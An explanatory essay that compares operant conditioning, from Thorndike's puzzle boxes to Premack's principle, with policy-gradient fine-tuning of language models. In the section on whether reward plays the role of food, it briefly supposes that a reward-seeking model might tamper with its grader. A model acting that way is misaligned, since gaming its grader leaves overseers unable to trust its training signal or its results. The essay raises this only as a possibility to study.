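# From Thorndike's law of effect to policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models

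## What it means to say that a language model is trained by conditioning

Operant conditioning is a change in behaviour that happens because consequences depend on that behaviour. The textbook case is a rat in a box with a lamp and a lever. Pressing the lever delivers a food pellet only while the lamp is on. After enough trials, the rat presses soon after the lamp comes on and mostly leaves the lever alone when it is off. Part of training a chatbot follows a similar process. A training program gives a language model a question, the model produces an answer, and a grader returns 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. After a 1, the program slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make it more likely to give the same answer to that question.

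The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who published his experiments on cats escaping from boxes in 1898, drew from such work the law of effect: acts followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation, and acts followed by discomfort less likely. Does that law cover the language model too, or do the two cases merely share some arithmetic? Developers now lean heavily on reinforcement learning, the engineers' name for training by reward. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a product head at Scale AI, a data company that works for DeepMind, Meta and Apple. He put reinforcement learning at more than half of the firm's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. (That is one vendor's account of its own business, so it is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.)

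### The vocabulary of conditioning

Psychologists distinguish operant conditioning, also called instrumental conditioning, from Pavlovian conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food, and the food arrived whether or not they salivated. In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's behavior, as when a rat gets a pellet only if it presses a lever.

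Watching an animal often isn't enough to tell which kind of conditioning is at work. A rat that hurries to the lever when the lamp comes on may do so because pressing has produced food, or because the lamp has come to predict food and hungry rats approach things that predict food. An experimenter can find out by keeping the lamp and the number of pellets the same but delivering the pellets regardless of what the rat does. If the rat then presses less, the link between pressing and food was sustaining the behavior.

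A *reinforcer* is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely, and a *punisher* is one that makes it less likely. A delicious pellet that doesn't change how often a rat presses a lever is therefore not a reinforcer. "Positive" and "negative" mean only that the consequence adds something or takes something away. A rat that presses a lever more because pressing switches off an electric shock is under *negative reinforcement*. This confuses people who come to machine learning, where a "negative reward" usually makes an answer less likely, an effect psychologists call punishment.

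The lamp is a *discriminative stimulus*, an antecedent that comes to control a response because the response has been reinforced in its presence. It marks the occasions when pressing is reinforced, but it doesn't force the press the way a tap below the knee forces a kick.

### The vocabulary of language-model training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the model works with *tokens*, which are chunks of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. The model produces an answer by repeating this step. The user's text is the *prompt*, and the whole sequence of tokens that the model generates in reply is the *completion*. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training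 changes the weights, which in ordinary use stay fixed while the model answers.

Most of that training is *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of existing text and a program adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. This is not much like an animal pressing a lever to get a reward, because the right token is already in the text whatever the model does.

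*Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from the pretrained weights, and two kinds matter for the comparison. In imitation, people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts this with training by reward, in which the model gets feedback on the quality of its own answer instead of an example to copy. This feedback may come from a second model trained on human comparisons of answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer against a known solution, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Unlike imitation, both methods require the language model to produce an answer before anything can strengthen it, just as the rat has to press before it gets fed, and this is where the resemblance is easiest to see.

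Two more terms come from reinforcement learning itself. A *policy* is the rule, usually a probability distribution, by which a learner picks an action in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities that it assigns to possible next tokens, given the prompt and whatever it has generated so far. A *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast some quantity would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. Put the two together and you get a *policy gradient* method, which changes the weights in the direction that raises expected reward, estimated from answers that the model has actually produced. (*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the name to nothing deeper than this: the thing whose gradient one takes is called the policy.)

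Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?" and the model gives the completion "102" a probability of 20 per cent. It generates "102", and the grader returns 1. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes "102" more likely after that prompt. The probability is now, say, 21 per cent, and because the probabilities of all possible completions add up to one, the combined probability of the others has fallen by one percentage point. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reward stage of RLHF as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of unfavoured ones. This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, with answers in place of acts.

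### Who makes the comparison, and how strongly

Well-credentialed people in both psychology and AI make the comparison seriously. *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, a Harvard Gazette explainer for general readers from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes the rat, the light and the lever. It credits the method to B.F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who invented the box, and adds that "there's an important thread linking Skinner's work with the ongoing AI renaissance." In Nautilus' *The Evolutionary Arc From Pigeon Brains to Machine Consciousness*, Edward Wasserman, who has studied pigeons for more than forty years, states the law of effect and adds that this mechanism "is what powers computers". Wasserman's claim is far too broad if taken literally, since pretraining alone is a large exception.

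Richard Sutton, who with Andrew Barto did most to build modern reinforcement learning, told Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, that their approach is "basically instrumental learning." He was describing an agent that he and Barto began to design in the late 1970s, which would explore and influence its surroundings as a rat or pigeon does. He was not describing chatbots, and in the same article he wants future agents to depend less on human dialogue than language models do. Crair, not Sutton, extends the lineage from animal learning to the products of OpenAI and Google.

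Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, make a narrower claim about the term "reward", which they write "emerged from the study of operant conditioning, animal behavior, and the *Law of Effect*". This helps explain the word's origin, but it doesn't support a claim about how anything learns. By their own account, much of the mathematics came instead from optimal control, the branch of engineering concerned with finding the best way to steer a system.

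*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest version of the claim, calling reinforcement learning "in its formal structure, a behaviourist learning system". It matches the two point by point. Both describe learning through observable rewards and actions, leave out internal processes, apply one account to humans and animals (reinforcement learning by imitating it), and end in something like habit. But a theory can leave out internal processes that the learner still has. Behaviourists chose not to theorise about what goes on inside the animal, though the rat had a brain, and a theory of reward can likewise leave out a network's internal structure. The paper's family tree also traces deep learning to cognitivism, the school that replaced behaviourism and put internal representation first. A language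 model is a deep network before anyone rewards it, so by this genealogy it descends from both schools.

### A form that many learning rules share

Much of the comparison's appeal comes from one line of arithmetic. In words, many learning rules have this form:

*change = learning rate × surprise × a measure of what was responsible*

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Surprise is the difference between the actual and expected outcomes. The last factor assigns credit. In a rule for an animal, it may record which signals were present, and in a rule for a network, it measures how each weight affected the answer.

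If the grader has so far passed one in four of the model's answers to a prompt, the expected reward is 0.25. A pass is then a surprise of +0.75, and a fail is a surprise of −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, a pass gives a step of 0.075, which is multiplied by each weight's share of the responsibility. If the model always passes, the expected reward is 1 and the surprise is zero, so another pass does not change the weights. Brains seem to contain something comparable. Josić, a researcher at the University of Houston, describes cells that respond when an animal's prediction of reward suddenly jumps, rather than when the reward arrives.

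This shared form does not prove that a language model is trained by conditioning, because the same form appears where nobody would speak of conditioning. Suppose we fit a straight line of house price against floor area by making small corrections. Each correction to the slope is a learning rate times the error in the predicted price times the floor area of the house. In the simplest models of natural selection, a beetle variety's share of the population grows in proportion to its present share times the amount by which its fitness exceeds the average. *Evolutionary Connectionism* cites a literature on exact mathematical correspondences between models of selection and models of learning, and lists Skinner among those who drew the analogy. A well-known rule for *Pavlovian* learning also has this form, so the form does not even distinguish Pavlovian from operant conditioning.

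A mismatch between a language model's learning rule and the one animals follow would also be weak evidence that the model isn't trained by conditioning. Psychologists still disagree about which rule rats follow, but this doesn't lead any of them to doubt that rats can be conditioned.

### Four tests

The claim that a language model is "trained by conditioning" needs to be broken into parts. The four tests below are a provisional way to do that, and neither psychology nor machine learning has agreed on them as a standard.

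1. *Same equation*: does the rule that changes the model match a rule that describes how animals change?
2. *Same function*: does behaviour change because consequences depend on it, and does it come under the control of what precedes it?
3. *Same regularities*: do the characteristic findings of the animal laboratory show up in the model?
4. *Same role*: does the consequence do in the model what food does in the rat?

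To pass the equation test, the two rules have to match term for term, not just in the loose form above, and each term has to stand for the same sort of quantity in both. The rule for animals also has to be true, since matching a rule that rats don't follow, however elegant, wouldn't make fine-tuning like animal learning. The test fails if the best account of animal learning needs a quantity that has no counterpart in fine-tuning, or the reverse. Given the examples of the beetles and the house prices, passing this test means less than passing any of the other three.

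The function test deliberately ignores mechanism. The psychologists De Houwer and Hughes, in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, propose a functional definition of learning that applies to all four. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explains that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so defining learning by storage makes them very hard to compare. *Machine Psychology*, which brings operant conditioning into research on artificial intelligence, also takes a functional view. It treats the organism as a participant in an arrangement of stimuli, responses and consequences, not as the cause of the behaviour. By contrast, *Learning*, which also seeks a single definition for animals, networks and groups, sets conditions on what happens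 inside the system, requiring that it process information and that its own properties change as a result.

To test whether a language model is trained by conditioning, one can shuffle the grades so that the model receives as many 1s as before, but they no longer depend on its answers. The model passes only if shuffling removes the improvement and the effect of reward depends on the prompt. A model rewarded for answering "102" to "17 times 6" should not start answering "102" to everything. Passing would be a real finding, but the definition is broad enough to include genes and groups, so many other systems would meet it too.

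The regularities test checks a language model for the many effects found in laboratory studies of conditioning. In *extinction*, a response fades when the reinforcer stops coming. In *blocking*, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone added to the light. *Motivation* also affects behavior, so a rat that has eaten its fill presses a lever less, though it has forgotten nothing. *Superstition* is the strengthening of an act that happened to precede a reward without producing it. The model passes on an effect if it appears under a comparable procedure and nobody has built it in by hand. It fails if the effect is absent, runs the other way, or has no possible counterpart in a language model, and satiety may have none. The results could well be mixed, in which case it matters which effects carry over.

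Researchers have begun to run this sort of check. In 1929 Blodgett showed that rats that had explored a maze without reward abruptly improved at running it once food was placed there, an effect known as latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) claims a counterpart in language models. Psychologists used Blodgett's result against simple accounts in which reward stamps in responses, so if the claim holds up, language models resemble rats in a way that those accounts don't explain.

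The role test depends on what happens inside the learner. The rat sees the pellet, eats it, wants it more when hungry, and may learn a different route to it if the lever jams, whereas the grader's 1 is a number that the training program uses to compute an update. Lambert and colleagues quote Singh, Lewis and Barto, who say that rewards in a reinforcement-learning system correspond to *primary* rewards, which evolution has wired into animals because they bear on reproductive success. Lambert and colleagues contrast such rewards with the scores of an RLHF reward model, which pools the preferences of many people.

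A model passes this test if the reward, or something that stands for it, plays the role in the model's processing that food plays in the rat's. The model would have to register the reward, value it more or less depending on its own state, and act to get it. A model fails if the reward only scales the change in its weights. A model that seeks reward might pursue it in ways nobody intended, including tampering with the grader. If a model fails the test, the reward explains how its habits arose but not what, if anything, it seeks.

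## 1898–1932: Thorndike's puzzle boxes and the law of effect

In the 1890s there was already a dispute about whether an animal learns what its behaviour leads to or only picks up a habit. Most books on animal minds relied on stories about clever pets, which Thorndike distrusted. He pointed out that people tell their friends about the lost dog that finds its way home, but not about all the dogs that stay lost. So he ran experiments on cats, dogs and chicks, and published them in an 1898 monograph, which he reprinted in his book *Animal Intelligence* (1911).

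Thorndike shut a hungry animal in a box, left food in sight outside, and timed how long the animal took to get out. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of him, the kind of task was new. Earlier experimenters had given learners a fixed lesson, such as a poem to memorise, whereas Thorndike's animals could respond in many ways and would probably get it wrong at first.

### Twelve cats and their boxes

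Thorndike used twelve cats, all but one of them under a year old. A typical box was 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with bars across the front and a bolt on the door. Once the cat loosened the bolt, a weight on a string pulled the door open. In box A, a string ran from the bolt to a wire loop six inches above the floor, and a cat could get out by clawing or biting the loop, or by rubbing against it in the right way. In box C, the cat had to turn a wooden button, and in box G, it had to press a thumb latch and push the door. In box Z, Thorndike opened the door himself when the cat licked itself.

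A cat that was new to all this didn't examine the box. It squeezed, clawed and bit at whatever it could reach, often for eight or ten minutes without a break, and paid surprisingly little attention to the fish outside. At some point it would catch the loop by accident, get out and eat. Thorndike then put it back and started the clock again. The table gives cat 12's times in box A over 24 trials, in groups of six:

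| Trials | Seconds to escape | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28 | 64 |
| 7 to 12 | 20, 30, 22, 11, 15, 20 | 20 |
| 13 to 18 | 12, 10, 14, 10, 8, 8 | 10 |
| 19 to 24 | 5, 10, 8, 6, 6, 7 | 7 |

The escape times fall unevenly (the third escape took three times as long as the second), but there is no single trial at which the cat seems to have worked out how to escape.

Thorndike read such curves as evidence against reasoning. A cat that had worked out what the loop does would use it at once on every later trial, so its times would drop suddenly and stay low. He found no such drop for any complicated act. He allowed that one lucky success might be enough to teach a very simple act, so a sudden drop there would not prove reasoning. Some of the failures are even harder to reconcile with an animal understanding the latch. Cat 1 got out of the thumb-latch box in 50 seconds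 on its fourth trial, took 15 minutes on its fifth, and failed on each of its last four, the final one lasting an hour.

This is good evidence that the cats didn't understand the latches, but weaker evidence that cats can't reason, because some of the boxes gave them little to reason about. In one version of the loop box, the string ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, and a cat couldn't have worked out by reasoning that licking would lead to an open door. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, answered Thorndike at length with experiments on chimpanzees. *The irreconcilability of insight* recounts the best-known of these, in which the chimpanzees did nothing for a while and then suddenly stacked boxes to reach bananas hanging overhead. Thorndike had claimed his results for mammals in general but excepted the primates, so Köhler's experiments didn't necessarily contradict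 him.

### The bond between situation and response

A gradual curve also doesn't show what the cat is learning. It might be learning that the loop leads to fish, or it might just be acquiring an urge to claw the loop whenever it is in that box. The first view was the usual one, but Thorndike thought it was wrong and had two experiments to support him. He attributed the view to C. Lloyd Morgan, whom he considered the best comparative psychologist of the day. On this view, the sight of the loop reminds the cat of pulling it and of eating, so the cat pulls.

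In one of them, he made three cats walk into a box through the door, over and over, and let each escape to a piece of fish. Eventually they began walking in unprompted, the first time being on the 18th, 26th and 37th trials. He dropped three other cats in through a hole in the top. They had the same chance to connect being in the box with getting fish, but none had gone in by itself after 50, 60 and 75 trials. Thorndike's explanation was that only the first three cats had ever made the movement of going in. (Six cats are not many, and a hole in a roof may simply be less inviting than a door.)

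In the other experiment, he used an animal's paw to work the mechanism, then let the animal out to eat. He did this with animals that had failed to escape on their own, 30 to 141 times each. In all ten tests, the animal still couldn't get out when he left it alone. When he guided cats through acts they could discover for themselves, they mostly ignored his method. For example, he turned the button with cat 6's right paw, but cat 6 settled on using its nose.

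So these animals had to perform an act themselves before they could learn from its success. A language model trained by reward must likewise produce an output before the reward can reinforce it. When trained by imitation, however, the model can learn from text it didn't produce, much as if an animal could learn an act by having its paw guided through it.

Thorndike was less certain about whether cats have ideas. He would clap four times, say "I must feed those cats", wait ten seconds, and then carry fish to the cage. After 30 to 60 trials, the cats climbed the netting before he had reached for the fish. He thought the signal probably made them think of the coming fish. In 1898 he believed that cats have a few such ideas but don't rely on them to escape from a puzzle box.

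In Thorndike's account, the fish strengthens the cat's connection between a situation (the inside of box A) and a response (clawing the loop). Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that this satisfying outcome is not itself part of the association, a point he thinks psychologists often miss. The cat comes to feel like clawing the loop when it is in the box, and it need not expect anything to follow.

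To see what this commits Thorndike to, suppose that a cat has mastered box A and then, somewhere else, learns that this sort of fish makes it sick. Put the cat back in the box, and on the pure bond account it should claw the loop as promptly as ever, at least until the new outcome has had time to weaken the bond. Nothing in the bond refers to fish. (Later experiments give good reason to think that animals do learn about the outcome, too.)

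In the fine-tuning described earlier, the grade changes the weights, and the model need not represent the grade or expect another one. Thorndike's theory gave the fish almost the same role. If he was right about cats, a number that only scales the change in the weights already does in the model what food does in the animal, and the role test is easy to pass. But if cats also learn to expect the fish, Thorndike's theory may describe the language model better than it describes cats.

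### The two laws of 1911

In 1898 Thorndike wrote of pleasure "stamping in" the successful impulse, and Hearst dates the first printed use of the name "law of effect" to 1905. The standard statement comes from a later chapter of Thorndike (1911). Thorndike claims there that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction at once or very soon afterwards will "other things being equal, be more firmly connected with the situation", so they become more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection and makes the response less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

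Without the clause about the situation, the law would imply that a cat given fish for clawing a loop should claw more everywhere. Thorndike's cats did not distinguish situations finely, though. Cats that climbed when he announced feeding time climbed just as readily when he said "To-day is Tuesday", and others pawed at the place where a loop had been after he removed it.

In Thorndike's law, greater satisfaction or discomfort changes a bond more, but there is no term for what the animal expected. The law therefore differs from the general learning rule in which the change is proportional to surprise, although it looks similar. If a cat finds the hundredth fish as satisfying as the first, the hundredth should strengthen the bond as much, other things being equal.

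The law of effect holds "other things being equal", and those things include delay and attention. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after the cat turned a button. He judged that a cat would learn the first fastest and almost certainly never learn the last. A cat that happens to nudge the button with its nose while clawing somewhere else will learn less from its success, because its attention is on the clawing.

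Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to reach or keep. Critics later called this definition circular. He also proposed, as an admitted guess, that a connection's strength is some condition of the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, that makes a current more likely to take one path than another. The weights of a neural network play a similar role.

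Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, reviews a more basic objection. The cat has finished clawing by the time it eats, so critics asked how eating could affect the clawing. Thorndike replied that some physical trace of the connection must outlast the act. Postman thought the dispute was largely verbal, since experimenters can only measure the effect on the next occasion. In language model training, the program handles the delay by keeping a copy of the completion until it is graded.

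Thorndike's other law was the *law of exercise*. According to this law, repeating a response in a situation strengthens the connection between them, in proportion to the number, vigour and duration of the repetitions, even if nothing pleasant follows. He claimed that the two laws together account for all learning, including what people usually attribute to imitation or reasoning.

### Right, wrong and the truncated law

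Thorndike gave up animal experiments soon after 1900 and returned to studying learning around 1930, mostly in people. He published much of the new work in *The fundamentals of learning* (1932), a 638-page book written with his staff at Columbia's Teachers College. The work led him to say "I was wrong" about his earlier views.

Thorndike abandoned the law of exercise first. As Hearst describes it, he asked blindfolded people to draw a four-inch line hundreds of times without telling them how they were doing. The lengths that a person drew most often at the start did not become more common, as they should have if repetition alone strengthened a response. When he told people how long each line was, they improved. He concluded that repetition matters mainly because it gives the law of effect more chances to operate.

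Then he turned to punishment. In the best-known design, the experimenter showed a person a Spanish word and five English words, and the person had to pick the translation. The experimenter said "right" or "wrong" after each choice and later went through the list again. Thorndike and G. Forlano, in *The influence of increase and decrease of the amount of reward*, describe a version with four trials and a small payment for each right choice. (Raising the payment from 0.1 to 0.4 cent increased learning, but doubling it again to 0.8 did not clearly help, which is awkward for the claim that greater satisfaction means greater strengthening.)

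With five choices, someone guessing at random will repeat an earlier choice 20 per cent of the time. Thorndike used that figure as his baseline and found that people repeated choices called "right" more often than chance, but "wrong" did not seem to reduce repetition. He found the same thing with chicks choosing among three alleys. One alley led to a minute of grain and company, and the other two led to 30 seconds shut in a small space. The reward strengthened the choice before it, but confinement had little if any effect.

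He therefore reduced his law to the *truncated law of effect*, in which reward directly strengthens a connection but punishment does little to weaken one. Punishment may still help indirectly, by making the animal vary its behaviour until it does something that brings a reward.

The main problem with this conclusion is its baseline of 20 per cent, the rate expected from blind guessing. People have favourite answers, and they may repeat a choice just because they made it before. If people who hear nothing after choosing would repeat 30 per cent of their choices, and people who hear "wrong" repeat 20 per cent, then "wrong" removes a third of the repetitions, even though it seems to do nothing when compared with guessing. Postman reports that experimenters who used an observed baseline of this kind found that "wrong" weakens a response about as much as "right" strengthens one. Thorndike's group,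 however, still found no weakening after allowing for favourite answers.

*Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning*, a later paper, compared people who heard "right" or "wrong" with people who got no feedback. People repeated choices marked "wrong" at the chance level, as Thorndike had found. But people without feedback repeated their choices more often than chance, which suggests that "wrong" does suppress a choice. They even repeated them more often than people repeated choices marked "right", which makes it harder to use these tasks to show that "right" stamps a choice in.

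There are other reasons to doubt the asymmetry. A subject who hears "right" knows the answer, while one who hears "wrong" still has four candidates, so the two words differ in information as well as in pleasantness. For the chicks, thirty seconds in a small space was a mild punishment compared with the reward of a minute with food and other chicks. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that a chick was often reluctant to enter any alley straight after confinement, and that the experimenters left those trials out of the count. Postman also lists dozens of studies, mostly with electric shock, in which punishment improved learning, though its effect depended on its strength, its timing and the difficulty of the task.

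Thorndike probably went too far in truncating his law. A language model could be said to follow the two-sided law of 1911, because when an answer earns less than the expected reward, the training program lowers its probability directly, by the same arithmetic that raises it when the answer earns more. If the truncated law were true of animals, fine-tuning would differ from animal learning in this respect, but the evidence for the truncated law is too weak to give that difference much importance.

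### The spread of effect

Thorndike continued to believe that reward works automatically, even if the learner doesn't understand it. In one experiment he asked people to pick the card with the longer lines. The lines were equal, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot. People who insisted they were judging only by length still came to choose the cards with inkblots. Hearst warns that it is hard to establish what such people have noticed, and that researchers now question many supposed cases of learning without awareness.

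Thorndike published the *spread of effect* in 1933 and considered it the most important result of his career. People heard a long list of words and answered each with a number from 1 to 10. If the experimenter called the answer to the fifth word "right" and the answers around it "wrong", people tended to repeat the wrong answers too on the next run through the list, and they repeated a wrong answer more often the closer it had been to the right one. Thorndike found this for words before the rewarded one as well as after it. Nobody has a sensible reason to repeat a wrong answer because it was next to a right one, so he concluded that the reward had also strengthened the answers near it.

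According to Hearst, after a huge amount of further research, psychologists now accept the effect for wrong answers immediately after the right one, but not for those before it. They usually explain the accepted part by *stimulus generalisation*, the tendency of a response learned in one situation to occur in similar ones. Here, the similar situations are neighbouring places in the list. Thorndike had considered this explanation and believed he could rule it out. If it is correct, his word lists don't show that a reward strengthens whatever happens to be nearby.

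## 1947–1974: Is the law of effect circular, and what counts as a reinforcer?

In his word experiments, Thorndike assumed that people find it satisfying to hear "right". Postman points out that Thorndike's group never seriously tried to check this independently of the learning. People repeated answers after hearing "right", which seemed to confirm that it was a satisfier, but if they hadn't, Thorndike could have decided that it wasn't one. Some psychologists suspected that the law of effect always worked like this, so that no experiment could count against it.

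### The charge of circularity

According to the law of effect, reinforcers make the behaviour they follow more likely. But a reinforcer is usually defined as a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. Under that definition, the law is circular and would be true even if no animal had ever learned anything.

Explanations that use the law have the same problem. If someone asks why a rat now presses a lever more often, the answer is that food reinforced the pressing, but the only evidence that the food was a reinforcer is that the rat presses more often. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, defends the law but shows how serious this problem could be. Something always follows a response, even if it is only the feeling of having moved, so whenever an animal learns, there is something that could be called the reinforcer.

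Thorndike did have an answer to this, at least on paper. His definition of a satisfying state depends on what the animal avoids and seeks, and an experimenter can check that before any training. Put a cat in an open room with some fish. If the cat walks over and stays, the fish is satisfying, and by the law of effect the cat should also learn to claw a loop for it. The cat might not, so the law could be false. (Walking over to fish may itself be something that earlier fish taught the cat, so the two tests aren't entirely separate. But passing the first still doesn't guarantee passing the second.)

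Thorndike later lost much of this advantage when he attributed the strengthening to an "O.K. reaction". This was an unknown reaction of the nerve cells, independent of sensory pleasure and largely independent of the satisfier's intensity. Postman objects that this reaction has no measurable properties, so a psychologist can infer it only after the animal has learned.

The best-known version of the complaint came from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1959 reviewed *Verbal Behavior*, the book in which Skinner tried to explain speech by reinforcement. With a rat in a box, an experimenter can point to the pellet and count the presses before and after it. Chomsky objected that Skinner applied the same term to speech without identifying anything comparable to the pellet. In Skinner's account, people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and a writer can get reinforcement from reaching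 readers centuries later. Chomsky concluded that calling something reinforcing, in this usage, only meant that somebody wants it or likes it. His argument doesn't undermine the rat experiments, but it does show that the term explains nothing about a conversation until someone identifies the event that followed the speaker's words and shows that the speaker used them more often because of it.

### Meehl's sunflower seeds

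Meehl distinguishes two ordinary meanings of "circular" and argues that neither applies. A definition is circular if it uses the word it defines, but someone who has never heard of reinforcement can still understand "response", "strength" and "increase", the terms used to define it. A proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion, but psychologists were running experiments to find out whether the law was true, which they wouldn't have done if they thought it true by definition. He grants that people still feel uncomfortable, and tries to address this by spelling out how one would discover a reinforcer from scratch.

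Meehl imagines a Martian who knows nothing about food or pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens after a right turn and not after a left one. The rat ends up near a green wall, with its body twisted to the right, in a box with knots in the wood, closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and in front of a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian then varies these one at a time. Only the seeds make much difference to which way the rat turns, and they work best when the rat hasn't eaten for a while.

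At this point the Martian may call the seeds a reinforcer, meaning only that they strengthen at least one response. This definition doesn't guarantee that any reinforcers exist. The Martian then tries the seeds with lever pressing, chain pulling, marble rolling and gnawing through paper, and they strengthen those responses too. Meehl calls a reinforcer *trans-situational* if it strengthens every response the animal can learn, and he calls the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational the *Weak Law of Effect*.

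This isn't circular, because the seeds qualify as a reinforcer in the maze and the prediction is about the lever. Meehl compares this to physics, which defines force as whatever accelerates a mass. Ørsted had to find out by experiment that an electric current would deflect a compass needle, since the definition didn't imply it, but nobody thinks this makes mechanics empty.

The law does allow an exception when a competing response interferes. Meehl doubts that anyone could use food to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, because the cat would eat the liver. If psychologists could explain every failure by some competing urge, the law would be unfalsifiable again. Meehl therefore requires them to identify the competing response, which is reasonable but relies on their honesty.

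Meehl is less successful with what he calls the *Strong Law of Effect*, according to which an animal never learns to do something more often without a trans-situational reinforcer. The latent learning of Blodgett's rats looks like a counterexample, though Meehl admits that the big drop in their errors came after food was introduced. A defender could argue that some slight reinforcer had already taught the rats a little, and that such earlier learning speeds up the effect of food. As long as the law doesn't specify amounts or times, it is hard to design an experiment that would refute it.

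Even the Weak Law requires us to try the seeds on at least one response before we can predict anything. Yet people usually know, without any trial, that a hungry rat will work for food. In *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner attributes this to a "crude survey" we have made by noticing what reinforces us. He warns that this works only when we resemble the learner.

### Drive reduction

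Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, looked for a property that all reinforcers share and that one could detect without a learning experiment. In 1943 he proposed that a consequence reinforces behaviour when it reduces a *need*. An animal has a need when it lacks something necessary for survival, such as food or water, or when its condition is far from optimal, such as when it is too cold. A need produces characteristic nerve signals, and Hull held that a response becomes stronger if it occurs close in time to a drop in those signals. A stimulus that repeatedly accompanies the reduction of a need becomes a *secondary reinforcer*. Hull used this idea to explain how animals learn from consequences that do not themselves reduce a need.

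Under this theory, the law of effect is fully empirical if physiologists can measure needs, but in 1950 they mostly couldn't. Meehl remarks that even hunger had no agreed physical basis, because experiments that cut the nerves to the internal organs had cast doubt on the obvious candidate, stomach contractions.

Experimenters could still test the theory with substances and activities that plainly reduced no need. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so a hungry rat that drinks it is as short of food as before. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported in 1950 that hungry rats learned to do things for saccharin anyway. One could reply that sweetness is a secondary reinforcer because sweet things nourished the rat earlier in life. But then saccharin should become less reinforcing as the rat keeps drinking it without being nourished, and Sheffield and Roby argued that it didn't.

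Other experiments used reinforcers other than food. Rats will press a bar to turn a light on or, in other circumstances, off, and they will press it for the chance to run in a wheel. Meehl mentions a colleague's preliminary finding that the click of an empty food dispenser could reinforce pressing in rats that had never heard it along with food.

Hull's followers could have posited a new need for each case. Meehl describes this option without endorsing it. A need would then be whatever state of the animal lets a stimulus reinforce, and a rat could have a need to hear a click. But under that definition, "reinforcers reduce needs" can't be false either, so the original problem of circularity remains.

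Deprivation also affects activities that have nothing to do with survival. Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, describes a capuchin monkey that pressed the same lever 4,109 times over 252 half-hour sessions. It pressed most after the longest gaps between sessions, about 65 hours, much as an animal may eat more after a longer fast. Hunger makes food a better reinforcer, but reinforcement doesn't seem to require reducing a bodily need.

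### Premack's principle

Premack instead looked at what an animal does when it is free to do as it likes. An experimenter leaves a rat with a lever and counts the presses, then leaves it with pellets and counts how many it eats. Premack called these the *independent rates* of pressing and eating. By his rule, the opportunity to do A reinforces B if and only if the independent rate of A is higher than that of B. On this view, the reinforcer is the eating more than the pellet, and food works so well in the laboratory because a hungry rat eats at a much higher rate than it presses levers.

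Premack's account isn't circular, because the experimenter measures how often each activity occurs before making one depend on the other. Premack tested it on a capuchin monkey, using a lever and a door. When only one device was available at a time, the monkey pressed the lever about 50 times a session and pushed the door about 100 times. He then locked the door so that the monkey had to press the lever before each push, and lever pressing rose to about 120. When the monkey instead had to push the door to unlock the lever, it pushed about 80 times, so the chance to press the lever had not reinforced pushing. One monkey isn't much evidence, and Premack presents the result mainly as an illustration of his method.

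Premack also ran an experiment with all 33 children in a first-grade class. Each child spent 15 minutes with free access to a pinball machine and a dispenser of small chocolates. He called the 61 per cent who played more often than they ate "manipulators" and the rest "eaters". A few days later, he made some of the manipulators eat a chocolate before each turn at pinball, and they ate on average 25.5 more chocolates than before. Manipulators who could play freely ate only 5 more. One child, who ate 81 more, raised the first average, but the medians of 19 and 4 still differ clearly. Eaters who had to play pinball to get chocolate increased their playing by an average of 9.4 turns, compared with 2 for eaters with free access to chocolate.

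So chocolate reinforced pinball for some children, and pinball reinforced eating chocolate for others. (The experimenter prompted children who got stuck by wondering aloud what would happen if they ate a piece of candy, but stopped once a child had done both things in the required order.) Premack suspected that a child's type could change, and that a manipulator who went without food for long enough would become an eater.

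He produced such a reversal in rats by changing what they were deprived of. *The economics of reinforcement*, a teaching handout on this work, summarises the result in two graphs. A rat with plenty of water runs more than it drinks, and will drink more to get a chance to run. When a rat is thirsty, it drinks more than it runs, and will run more to get a chance to drink.

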